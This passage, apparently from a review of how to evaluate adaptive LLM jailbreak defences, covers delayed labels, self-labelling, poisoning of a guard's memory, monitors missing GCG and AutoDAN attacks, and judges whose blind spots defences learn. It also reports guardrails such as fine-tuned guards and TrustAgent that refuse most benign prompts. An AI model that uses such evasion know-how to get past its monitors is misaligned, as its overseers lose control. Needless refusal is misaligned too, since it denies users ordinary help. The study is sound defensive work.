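| Step | Prompt classified | Labels already learned | Label that arrives next |
|---|---|---|---|
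| 1 | x_1 | None | None |
| 4 | x_4 | None | x_1 |
| 5 | x_5 | x_1 | x_2 |
| 6 | x_6 | x_1, x_2 | x_3 |

This delay lowers the template memoriser's score by as much as an equal gap does in the near-future test. The evaluator chose the gap in that test, but this delay should match the operator's real one. If 50 attacks arrive each day and review takes two days, about 100 will reach the defence before the first label arrives.

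Gomes and colleagues demonstrate the effect with 100,000 artificial data points whose classification rule changes abruptly three times. Their model monitors its own error rate and partly resets itself when the rate rises. When the labels arrived 10,000 items late, the model detected the changes about 10,000 items late. In the meantime, its accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing on a balanced two-class problem.

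Banks have long had this problem with card fraud, because it can take days or weeks to learn whether a payment was genuine. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning*, Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues (2024) included this delay in their evaluation. The model predicts when a transaction arrives, and the program holds the transaction in a buffer until its label can be used for scoring and training. They found that, with delayed labels, updating after every item was no better overall than retraining in batches. Their data were tables of transactions rather than text, but the result is a reason to doubt rankings of jailbreak defences from tests with instant labels.

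Amekoe and colleagues also note that the delay depends on the label. Fraud is usually discovered quickly, but a bank has to wait a fixed period before it can label most genuine payments as genuine. Jailbreaks are probably similar, since someone may report a harmful answer within hours, but nobody reports a harmless prompt. The first labels to arrive would then be mostly "unsafe", which could make the defence refuse too much. An evaluator can simulate this by delaying "safe" labels longer than "unsafe" ones.

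Some labels never arrive. Gomes and colleagues propose simulating this by deleting labels at random from a fully labelled stream. Random deletion is probably too easy a test for jailbreak defences, because the missing labels will often belong to attacks that nobody noticed. A stricter test would delete the label of any attack that neither the defence nor a simulated reviewer flagged.

The evaluator still has the true labels and can score each prediction immediately. Only the first prediction for each prompt counts, because a later version of the defence that recognises the jailbreak can't undo the answer the model already gave.

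### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Using the defence's own predictions as labels avoids the delay and the cost. Piet and colleagues tested this on their dated stream of jailbreaks from 2023. Each week, the current detector labelled that week's prompts. The researchers treated these labels as correct, added the labelled prompts to all the earlier data and trained a new detector for the following week. People had labelled only the prompts from the initial period. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught.

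| Initial data | Retraining | False positive rate | No retraining | Own labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

In the first row, nine months of free labels did as well as nine months of perfect ones. This row is the most reliable, because Piet and colleagues repeated those runs with ten random seeds, and the margin with retraining was less than 0.1 points. They ran the other experiments once, so the small differences between the lower rows may be due to chance.

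Self-labelling worked much less well with one week of initial data. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, weekly retraining on the detector's own labels caught 99.8% of jailbreaks after a one-month start but 97.3% after a one-week start. The detector with the shorter start couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1%, and with monthly retraining it did no better than a detector that was never retrained. None of these weaknesses showed up when the detector was retrained on true labels, since it then caught at least 99.6% of jailbreaks in every row.

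They also hid differences between models. Piet and colleagues repeated the experiment with TinyLlama, a smaller model, and with a version of the original model in which they trained only a final classification layer. These are the results at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Detector | No retraining | Own labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 3 billion parameters | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
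| TinyLlama | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Final layer only | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

An evaluator who used true labels would narrowly rank the final-layer version first, and might choose it because it takes less compute to train. But when that version was retrained on its own labels, it caught fewer jailbreaks than it would have with no retraining.

Choosing which prompts to learn from didn't help either. To save computation, Piet and colleagues retrained the full model on only the half of the data it was least sure about. Detection fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, about the same as without retraining. A detector's labels are most likely to be wrong where it is unsure, so this selection probably increased the share of wrong labels. If people supplied the labels, the same selection might be a good use of their time.

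The self-labelling results still depend on true labels in one respect, because checking that a detector wrongly flags exactly 0.1% of benign prompts requires knowing which prompts are benign. An operator would have to set the threshold on an older labelled sample and accept that the real false-positive rate may drift.

### Slow drift and sudden change

Self-labelling works when each new jailbreak is similar enough to the old ones for the current detector to catch it. In a simple example, jailbreaks are points on a line, and the detector recognises anything within 3 units of a jailbreak it has learned. It has learned one at 0, and the attacks move 1 unit a week. Without retraining, it misses every attack after the third week. With weekly retraining, it catches the attack at 1 and learns it, so it can then recognise attacks as far as 4. The same thing happens each week, so it keeps catching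 the new attacks.

If the detector retrains only every four weeks, it catches the attacks at 1, 2 and 3 but misses the one at 4, then trains on that attack as a benign prompt. No retraining schedule lets it catch a new attack at 10, and each retraining teaches it that this attack is harmless.

The dated jailbreaks mostly drifted slowly. The fixed detector's confidence in them declined gradually over the months, so a retrained detector had time to adapt. The automated attacks GCG and AutoDAN were equivalent to the attack at 10. The regularly retrained detector caught 14% of the GCG prompts that produced harmful output and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that did.

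Piet and colleagues didn't retrain the detector on these attacks. It caught 12% of all 1,200 GCG prompts, successful or not, so self-labelling would probably have added about 144 of them to the training data as jailbreaks and 1,056 as benign. The exact rates are uncertain because the prompts came from only 24 attack strings, each paired with 50 payloads.

Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that identifies jailbreaks by their effect on a model. When a prompt has produced a harmful answer, the monitor uses a language model to separate the harmful request from the text around it. It then puts ten other harmful requests into the same text, each asking for a different kind of harm. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor labels the prompt a jailbreak. It caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN ones.

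The monitor is better than the detector at finding new attacks, but it can flag them only after the model has given a harmful answer. It also wrongly flagged 1% of benign prompts. In ordinary traffic, where jailbreaks are rare, that error rate could produce more false alarms than real discoveries. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using the monitor to alert human analysts rather than to retrain the detector automatically.

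### A separate reviewer, and false feedback

In Membrane's online tests, a reviewer model from a different family than the guard labelled each interaction without access to the benchmark's labels. When Choi and colleagues replaced the reviewer's labels with the true ones, the final F1 on HarmBench changed by at most 1.6 points for any attack. This is the right check to run, and the small difference suggests that the gains on HarmBench didn't depend on perfect feedback. The check doesn't measure how often the reviewer was wrong, and its mistakes could have a larger effect in a stream with few attacks, where false alarms make up more of the "unsafe" labels.

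The benchmark still supplied the benign twin that Membrane needs for each harmful request. An operator who catches a new attack would have to write or generate that twin. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe generating the twin during deployment as the next step. That step has not been tested, so the results show how Membrane learns when the verdicts are realistic but the examples are better matched than an operator could expect.

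An attacker can also deliberately supply false feedback. Choi and colleagues tested two kinds of poisoning, in which false entries made up 10% or 20% of the additions to the memory. Some entries described harmless requests as unsafe, to cause refusals, and others described harmful requests as safe.

An attacker who could influence only the feedback had a modest effect, raising the FRR from 10.8% to 15.4% and the ASR from 2.1% to 2.5% at the 20% rate. An attacker who could write directly to the memory raised the FRR to 32.1%, but the ASR still didn't exceed 2.5%. In these tests, poisoning did more to deny service to ordinary users than to let attacks through, so an evaluation that reported only ASR would have missed most of the damage.

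Giving less weight to entries from unverified sources returned the FRR to roughly its original level. This addressed entries written directly to the memory, but false feedback that passes through the normal learning process produces entries with full weight, so the operator still has to protect the source of the feedback. Choi and colleagues also leave out attackers who know the guard's instructions and design entries to exploit them.

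### When one judge teaches and scores

A reviewer model's mistakes are much harder to see if the same model also scores the test. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 harmful attacks, recognises 80 of them, and mistakes the other 20, all in Zulu, for harmless. Defence A learns from this reviewer and blocks only the 80 it recognised. Defence B learns from another source and blocks 72 of the 80 and 18 of the 20. The reviewer would count no successful attacks against A and 8 against B, although 20 got past A and 10 got past B.

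| | ASR according to the same judge | True ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 0% | 20% |
| Defence B | 8% | 10% |

The judge ranks the defences in the wrong order because A has learned to make the judge's mistakes. More test prompts wouldn't help, since the judge makes the same mistakes in every batch. In the extreme case, a defence that labels and scores its own prompts would always get a score of 100%.

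The work by Piet and colleagues has a mild form of this problem. They searched for jailbreaks among the benign prompts using Mistral's answers and OpenAI's moderation tool, and their monitor starts with the same model and tool. A jailbreak that this combination missed would still be labelled "benign", and the monitor would probably miss it again and be scored as correct. A different detector that caught it would be scored as raising a false alarm. The effect is probably small, because nearly all the jailbreaks in the dataset came from other sources.

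Choi and colleagues largely avoid the problem. In their main HarmBench tests, they compare the guard's decisions directly with the benchmark's labels, so no judge model affects its score. On AgentHarm, a judge decides whether the agent refused the tasks that the guard admitted. The researchers sent all 14,584 stored judgements from the two benchmarks to a second judge from an unrelated model family. No AgentHarm score changed by more than 0.3 points, and the ranking of the defences stayed the same.

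The second judge did disagree about the undefended model on HarmBench, where it put the ASR 10.4 points higher because it counted more of the encoded answers as compliance. Two judges can also agree because they make the same errors, so the evaluator should have people label a random sample of the test prompts, including some that every model classified as harmless.

### Detecting an unseen source

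If labels take a lot of work to collect, it helps to know when to start. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting that a stream of attacks no longer comes from any known source. A source here is one attack method used against one protected model. The detection method doesn't update a classifier or label individual prompts.

For each new prompt, it takes the protected model's internal representation and calculates the Mahalanobis distance to the average prompt from each known source. It then compares this distance with those of n calibration prompts that really came from the source:

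p_k(x) = (1 + number of calibration prompts from source k at least as far away) / (n + 1)

This is a conformal p-value. If 4 of 99 calibration prompts are at least as far away, then p = 5/100 = 0.05, so the new prompt would be unusual for that source. The detector, Persist-3, converts each p-value to −log p, which is larger for more unusual prompts. For each known source, it averages this value over the last ten prompts, and it keeps the smallest of these averages. It raises an alarm if the smallest average stays above a threshold for three steps in a row.

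Keeping the smallest average prevents a false alarm whenever an attacker switches between known methods. Prompts that come from a source average about 1 against it. Averages of 4.1, 3.6 and 0.9 against three known sources cause no alarm, because the prompts fit the third source well. Averages of 4.1, 3.6 and 2.9 would cause an alarm, because no known source fits and the smallest average exceeds the threshold of about 2.4 that Qian and colleagues used in one set-up.

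The method was tested by withholding each of 11 attack sources in turn. In streams of 1,000 attacks that switched to the withheld source halfway through, Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the switches. A variant that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Neither raised an alarm on any of 1,835 streams that each came from a single known source. Most of the missed switches were to sources that resembled a known one, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

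An alarm also doesn't show whether any particular prompt is harmful or whether a jailbreak succeeded. The method assumes that every prompt in the stream is an attack, so an operator would first have to separate attacks from ordinary traffic, which the guardrail already had difficulty doing. Harmless questions on a new subject might not fit any of the known sources either.

That assumption also affects the practical benefit. Qian and colleagues added the alarm to Prompt Guard 2, a jailbreak classifier from Meta, and sent every prompt after an alarm for stricter review. In streams that switched to an unseen source, the share of originally successful attacks intercepted rose from 30.4% to 37.4% with Persist-3 and to 40.0% with the cumulative variant. These figures assume that review always prevents the harmful answer. Reviewing every prompt after an alarm is reasonable when all of them are attacks,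 but in a bank's chat service the same rule would send every later customer to review.

The alarm is therefore best used to decide when to collect new labels. To add the new source to the known ones, the operator needs labelled prompts from that source, collected after the alarm and separate from the prompts that triggered it. Qian and colleagues describe this step but didn't test it.

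## Measuring adaptation, forgetting and false refusals

An adaptive defence that has learned ten waves has had at least eleven states, and each may do well on some attacks and badly on others. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) proposed a matrix of results for models that learn a series of tasks in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, and it also suits attack waves. R(i,j) is the score on the hold-out set of wave j after the defence has learned wave i, and row 0 holds the scores of the starting checkpoint. The evaluator tests every state on every hold-out set, including those for waves that haven't arrived yet.

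Here is an invented example with three waves. The scores are DSRs.

| State of the defence | Role-play | Base64 | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| After the role-play wave | 90% | 15% | 20% |
| After the Base64 wave | 94% | 90% | 50% |
| After the Zulu wave | 70% | 88% | 96% |

Three summaries come from this matrix. With T waves, they are:

Final average = [R(T,1) + … + R(T,T)] / T

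Backward transfer = average of R(T,j) − R(j,j) over waves 1 to T − 1

Forward transfer = average of R(j−1,j) − R(0,j) over waves 2 to T

The final average is (70 + 88 + 96) / 3 = 84.7%. Backward transfer compares the last row with the score just after each wave, which gives [(70 − 90) + (88 − 90)] / 2 = −11 points. A negative value means later waves damaged earlier learning. Forward transfer measures how much earlier waves improved the score on a new wave before it began, which gives [(15 − 10) + (50 − 20)] / 2 = 17.5 points. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato subtract the scores of a randomly initialised model instead of R(0,j). A guardrail has usually had a lot of training before its first wave, so using their baseline would count knowledge the defence already had as a gain from the waves.

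Papers sometimes define these metrics differently. *Gradient Episodic Memory with a Soft Constraint for Continual Learning* (2020) lists forgetting separately from backward transfer. A common definition of forgetting is the drop from the best earlier score to the final one. In the example, role-play peaked at 94% after the Base64 wave, so forgetting is [(94 − 70) + (90 − 88)] / 2 = 13 points instead of 11. The difference is larger for forward transfer, which *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) defines as the score after learning a task minus the score of a separate model trained only on that task. If separate runs from the starting checkpoint reached 92% on Base64 and 90% on Zulu, forward transfer by this definition would be [(90 − 92) + (96 − 90)] / 2 = 2 points. This measures how well the defence learned during a wave, while the earlier figure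 of 17.5 points measures protection before it.

Low forgetting means little on its own, because a frozen control forgets nothing. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained several systems on 20 tasks, each using handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. A set of small networks, one per task, had a backward transfer of zero but an average accuracy of only 56%. Their own method reached 86%, with a backward transfer of +5 points. The experiment also suggests that repeated training on each new attack could increase forgetting. A single network trained on the tasks in turn lost 8 points on earlier tasks with one pass through each task's data, and 40 points with five passes.

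One average per stage, published without the matrix, can't distinguish a hard new attack from forgetting. Wang and colleagues, whose image-classifier defence learns a sequence of attacks, report the average accuracy over all attacks met so far. It falls from 94.5% at the start to 78.2% after the ninth attack, including a drop from 82.8% to 78.2% in the last stage. If average accuracy on the first eight attacks had stayed the same in that stage, accuracy on the ninth would have to be 9 × 78.2 − 8 × 82.8, or about 41%. Any higher score on the ninth attack would mean that average accuracy on the earlier ones fell. The full row of nine scores would show which happened.

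The full matrix is quick to compute for a small guardrail. With ten waves and 50 held-out prompts in each, the evaluator classifies 500 prompts under each of 11 states. At the speeds that Yang and colleagues measured, this would take AdaptiveGuard about a minute and the larger Llama Guard about 100 minutes.

### How fast does the defence learn?

Testing only between waves doesn't show how many examples the defence needed. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest testing more often, up to once after every example, so that each column of the matrix becomes a learning curve. Evaluators can then report:

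- First-prompt success: the share of waves in which the defence catches the first attack.
- Cumulative errors: the number of attacks that got through during the wave.
- Examples to threshold: the number of examples the defence needed to reach a held-out DSR chosen before the experiment.

Suppose that two defences have these learning curves:

| Examples learned | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
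| DSR of defence A | 20% | 90% | 90% | 92% | 92% | 96% |
| DSR of defence B | 50% | 60% | 80% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

At a threshold of 90%, A needs one example and B needs three, but at 95%, A needs five and B still needs three. Someone who chose the threshold after seeing the curves could make either defence rank higher. The operator might not care which one does, because both are expected to miss 1.2 of the first six attacks.

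Early misses can add up even when the final attack success rate (ASR) looks good. If the ASR in Membrane's stream of 176 PAP attacks on AgentHarm had fallen in a straight line from 73.9% to 34.5%, about 95 attacks would have succeeded. Applying the final rate to the whole stream would give only 61.

Yang and colleagues measure how fast a defence adapts by the number of steps it takes to reach its best DSR, which is optimistic. A defence that reaches 60% after two examples and never improves gets a 2. One that reaches 98% after two examples and 100% after 38 gets a 38, although it is better throughout. This matters for Base64 and Zulu, where the guardrails often levelled off below their scores on simpler attacks.

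Noise makes the problem worse. Suppose the DSR on 50 held-out prompts after each of six updates is 84%, 96%, 90%, 92%, 90% and 92%. The summary would be "96% after two examples", but the average from the second update onwards is 92%. The 96% is probably a lucky peak, and an operator who stops after two updates can't identify it as the peak without the later results.

A better rule is to count the examples until the DSR has stayed above the threshold for, say, three tests in a row. As with early stopping, the reported DSR should come from prompts that were not used to apply the rule. The DSR may never reach the threshold on some waves, and the results should list these as "not reached in 50 examples". Leaving them out would make a defence that often fails to adapt look faster than it is.

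Haug and colleagues define two similar measures for data streams that change at a known time. The first is the difference in average performance between a window just after the change and one just before it. The second is the time until performance returns to its earlier average. An evaluator who builds the waves knows when each change happens, so both are easy to calculate. However, the formula for recovery time uses the first time step with a loss no higher than the earlier average. If each step contains one prompt, the loss is either 0 or 1, so one correct classification, even by chance, counts as full recovery. The evaluator should therefore calculate the loss over a batch or window of prompts.

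### The score of a filter that refuses everything

DSR and ASR both improve when a defence refuses more prompts, even if those prompts are harmless. An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that a defence can become much less accurate on ordinary inputs without any change in its average attack score. Their image defence includes a small network that sets how much weight to give the original classifier, which works well on unaltered pictures. When they removed this network, average accuracy on four attacks stayed at 85.3%, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 95.8% to 55.9%.

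The benign measure has to be one on which indiscriminate refusal scores badly, and F1 doesn't always qualify. Yang and colleagues check for forgetting with F1 on 640 unsafe and 314 safe prompts in ordinary language. The following calculation uses their counts but doesn't appear in their paper. A filter that refuses all 954 prompts catches every unsafe one, so its recall is 1, and its precision is 640 / 954 = 0.671. If "unsafe" is the positive class,

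F1 = 2 × 0.671 × 1 / (0.671 + 1) = 0.803.

| System after updating | F1 on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|
| Filter that refuses everything | 0.803 |
| AdaptiveGuard, full fine-tuning | 0.800 to 0.801 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, LoRA | 0.77 to 0.81, median 0.80 |
| AdaptiveGuard, LoRA | 0.848 to 0.856, median 0.852 |

The F1 scores for full fine-tuning after ten different techniques differ by no more than 0.001, which strengthens the earlier suspicion about this method. A guardrail that refused all 314 safe prompts and missed four unsafe ones would have an F1 score of exactly 0.800. Refusing almost every prompt would also explain why full fine-tuning reached a DSR of 100% in every wave.

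This doesn't prove that the model collapsed. A filter that caught 75% of the unsafe prompts and refused about 25% of the safe ones would also score 0.80. An explanation other than collapse is quite plausible for Llama Guard, whose scores vary more between waves. If the 8B version caught 72% of the unsafe prompts, as it did in the earlier test on plain requests, it would score 0.80 by refusing about 16% of the safe ones.

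The comparison is informative only if the reported F1 is for the unsafe class. Yang and colleagues write that they chose F1 "to account for both safe and unsafe classes", which might mean that they averaged the F1 scores of the two classes. In that case, a model that refused everything would have an F1 of 0 on the safe class and an average of 0.40, so a reported 0.80 would rule out collapse. Anyone relying on the comparison should first check the scoring code. The number of safe prompts that each updated model refused would show whether it had collapsed into refusing everything.

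Even AdaptiveGuard's score of 0.852 is compatible with very different rates of false refusal. If the score is for the unsafe class, it could mean catching 80% of unsafe prompts and refusing 16% of safe ones, or catching 90% and refusing 43%.

#### Membrane's F1

Choi and colleagues use the same name for a different score:

F1 = 2 × (1 − ASR) × (1 − FRR) / [(1 − ASR) + (1 − FRR)]

The score is the harmonic mean of the share of attacks refused and the share of benign prompts admitted. A filter that refuses everything has a false refusal rate (FRR) of 1, so it scores 0. A filter that admits everything also scores 0 if every attack then succeeds. The proportion of harmful prompts in the test set doesn't affect the score. It does affect unsafe-class F1, which would rise from 0.80 to 0.95 for the always-refuse filter if 90% of the prompts were unsafe.

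A defence can have the lowest attack success rate (ASR) and still refuse most benign tasks. On AgentHarm, TrustAgent, which adds written safety rules to an agent's planning, stopped every FlipAttack prompt, while Membrane let 0.9% through. But TrustAgent refused 80.7% of benign tasks, compared with 12.3% for Membrane. TrustAgent's F1 score was therefore only 32.4%, compared with 93.0% for Membrane.

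Choi and colleagues also compared Membrane's memory with fine-tuning the same Qwen3-8B guard on the interactions that had filled the memory, again withholding one attack at a time. The table gives averages or ranges over the six withheld attacks on HarmBench.

| Defence | ASR | FRR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard, frozen during the test | 0.9% | 17.5–20.4% | 88.9% |
| Membrane, frozen during the test | 23.5% | 2.5–5.0% | 84.8% |
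| Membrane, near the end of the stream | 12.7% | 3.6–5.4% | 90.9% |

Reporting only ASR would make fine-tuning look almost perfect. Choi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning raised the guard's general tendency to refuse instead of teaching it to recognise the withheld attack, and their other tests support this. XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard contain harmless prompts that other researchers wrote to resemble harmful ones. The original guard refused 16.0% of these prompts in XSTest and 56.9% in OR-Bench-Hard. Adding Membrane's frozen memory lowered those rates to 9.1% and 33.5%, while fine-tuning the original guard raised them to 52.5% and 94.1%.

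Membrane's 2-point advantage in F1 is less impressive, because it had by then learned from the withheld attack and the fine-tuned guard had not. When both are frozen, the fine-tuned guard has the higher F1. An operator choosing between them must decide how many false refusals to accept for each additional attack blocked, but F1 sets that trade-off regardless of the operator's preference. A defence with an ASR and FRR of 10% each has an F1 of 90%, and so does one with an ASR of 18.2% that never refuses a benign prompt.

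For the same reason, the performance matrix needs a benign counterpart built from the disguised harmless requests suggested earlier. In the three-wave example, the DSR on Zulu rose from 20% to 50% before the Zulu wave began. If the refusal rate on harmless Zulu prompts also rose by 30 percentage points, the defence had only become more likely to refuse unfamiliar text.

### When jailbreaks are rare

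Consider a service that receives 100,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are jailbreaks, and a choice between two guardrails:

| | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| DSR | 95% | 80% |
| FRR | 5% | 0.1% |
| F1 by Membrane's formula | 95% | 89% |
| Jailbreaks caught per day | 95 | 80 |
| Benign prompts refused per day | 4,995 | 100 |
| Share of refused prompts that are jailbreaks | 1.9% | 44% |

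A has the better F1, but it refuses about 326 more harmless prompts for each extra jailbreak it catches. That might be acceptable if the jailbreaks ask for help with biological weapons, but it would be unreasonable if they ask how to avoid a road toll.

A and B could even be the same classifier at two thresholds. Comparing defences at a fixed false positive rate, as recommended earlier, rules this out.

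It helps to report two results after each wave. The result at the old threshold shows what users would experience. The result after resetting the threshold to restore the fixed FRR shows whether the defence now separates attacks from benign prompts better. If the DSR rises at the old threshold but not after the reset, the update mainly made the defence refuse more. Some guardrails, including many that use a language model as the judge, return only "safe" or "unsafe" and have no threshold to adjust, so the evaluator can report their DSR and FRR as a pair. One defence is then clearly better than another only if it does at least as well on both measures and better on at least one.

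Verifying a low false refusal rate (FRR) takes many benign prompts. Yang and colleagues used 314 safe prompts, so a single refusal raises the measured rate by about 0.3 percentage points. To show with 95% confidence that the FRR is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs to test about 3,000 benign prompts and see no refusals.

### How certain is a perfect score?

A guardrail that catches 50 of 50 held-out jailbreaks has a measured DSR of 100%. The usual margin of error, 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n], is zero when p = 1, which is plainly wrong. The Wilson interval handles this case better. For a perfect score its lower limit is

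n / (n + 1.96²) = 50 / 53.84 = 92.9%.

Raising the lower limit to 99% would take 381 prompts without a miss. Choi and colleagues report the same kind of interval for their results. Membrane let through none of 320 FlipAttack prompts on HarmBench, and they give an upper limit of 1.2% for the attack's success rate.

This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but prompts that share a template tend to succeed or fail together. The 50 AIM prompts are a reasonable sample for a claim about AIM with new payloads, but closer to one observation for a claim about new techniques. If a defence catches every prompt in ten waves of 50, the lower limit is 99.2% when all 500 prompts count as independent, but 72% when each wave counts once.

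Most results fall between these extremes, and resampling whole waves gives a more realistic margin. The evaluator draws ten waves at random from the ten in the experiment, allowing repeats, and calculates the average DSR. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Suppose a defence catches everything in nine waves and half the attacks in the tenth, for an average of 95%. Treating the prompts as independent gives an interval of about 93% to 97%. Resampling waves gives 85% to 100%, because some draws include the bad wave three times and others leave it out. If every wave has a perfect score, every draw is identical and the method fails, so it is better to count waves as above.

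If a defence carries its state from wave to wave, the margin of error should also reflect the order of the waves. Reshuffling saved results can't show what another order would have produced, so the evaluator has to run the defence in several orders and resample those complete runs as well as the waves. Adding orders doesn't replace adding techniques, because twenty orders of the same ten techniques give a precise estimate for those ten but little information about an eleventh.

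#### Comparing two defences on the same prompts

Choi and colleagues advise readers to treat two guards as indistinguishable on an attack if their rates differ by less than the half-width of the interval, which is up to 5.4 points on HarmBench and 7.3 on AgentHarm. This is sensible for readers who have only the published percentages. Readers who have the individual predictions can compare the guards more precisely, because both guards judged the same requests.

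Suppose that defence A catches 272 of 320 attacks (85%) and defence B catches 256 (80%). An ordinary test for two independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the 5-point gap could easily be chance. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results, ignores the prompts on which the defences agree and looks only at the others:

| Caught only by A | Caught only by B | Difference | p-value |
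|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 16 prompts | 0.002 |
| 56 | 40 | 16 prompts | 0.13 |

Both rows have the same DSRs. In the first, the defences disagree on only 24 prompts and A is right on 20 of them, which would rarely happen by chance if they were equally good. In the second, they disagree so often that a lead of 16 could easily arise by chance. Publishing each defence's prediction for every prompt would let readers run this test.

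McNemar's test also assumes independent prompts. If the claim is about techniques in general, the evaluator should compare the defences wave by wave and count how many waves each one wins. Winning nine waves out of ten gives a two-sided p-value of 0.02, and winning eight gives 0.11. With three waves, even winning all of them gives only 0.25. This wave-level test needs at least six waves to reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, however many prompts each wave contains.

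Tests of statistical significance are uncommon in research on data streams, according to Haug and colleagues. When significance matters, they recommend running several copies of the model in parallel. For each new item, one randomly chosen copy makes a prediction and the others train on the item. Ten copies need roughly ten times as much compute, and the variation between them shows how much the result depends on which examples the defence learned from. For a jailbreak defence, this would still leave out the effect of order, because all the copies see the waves in the same order.
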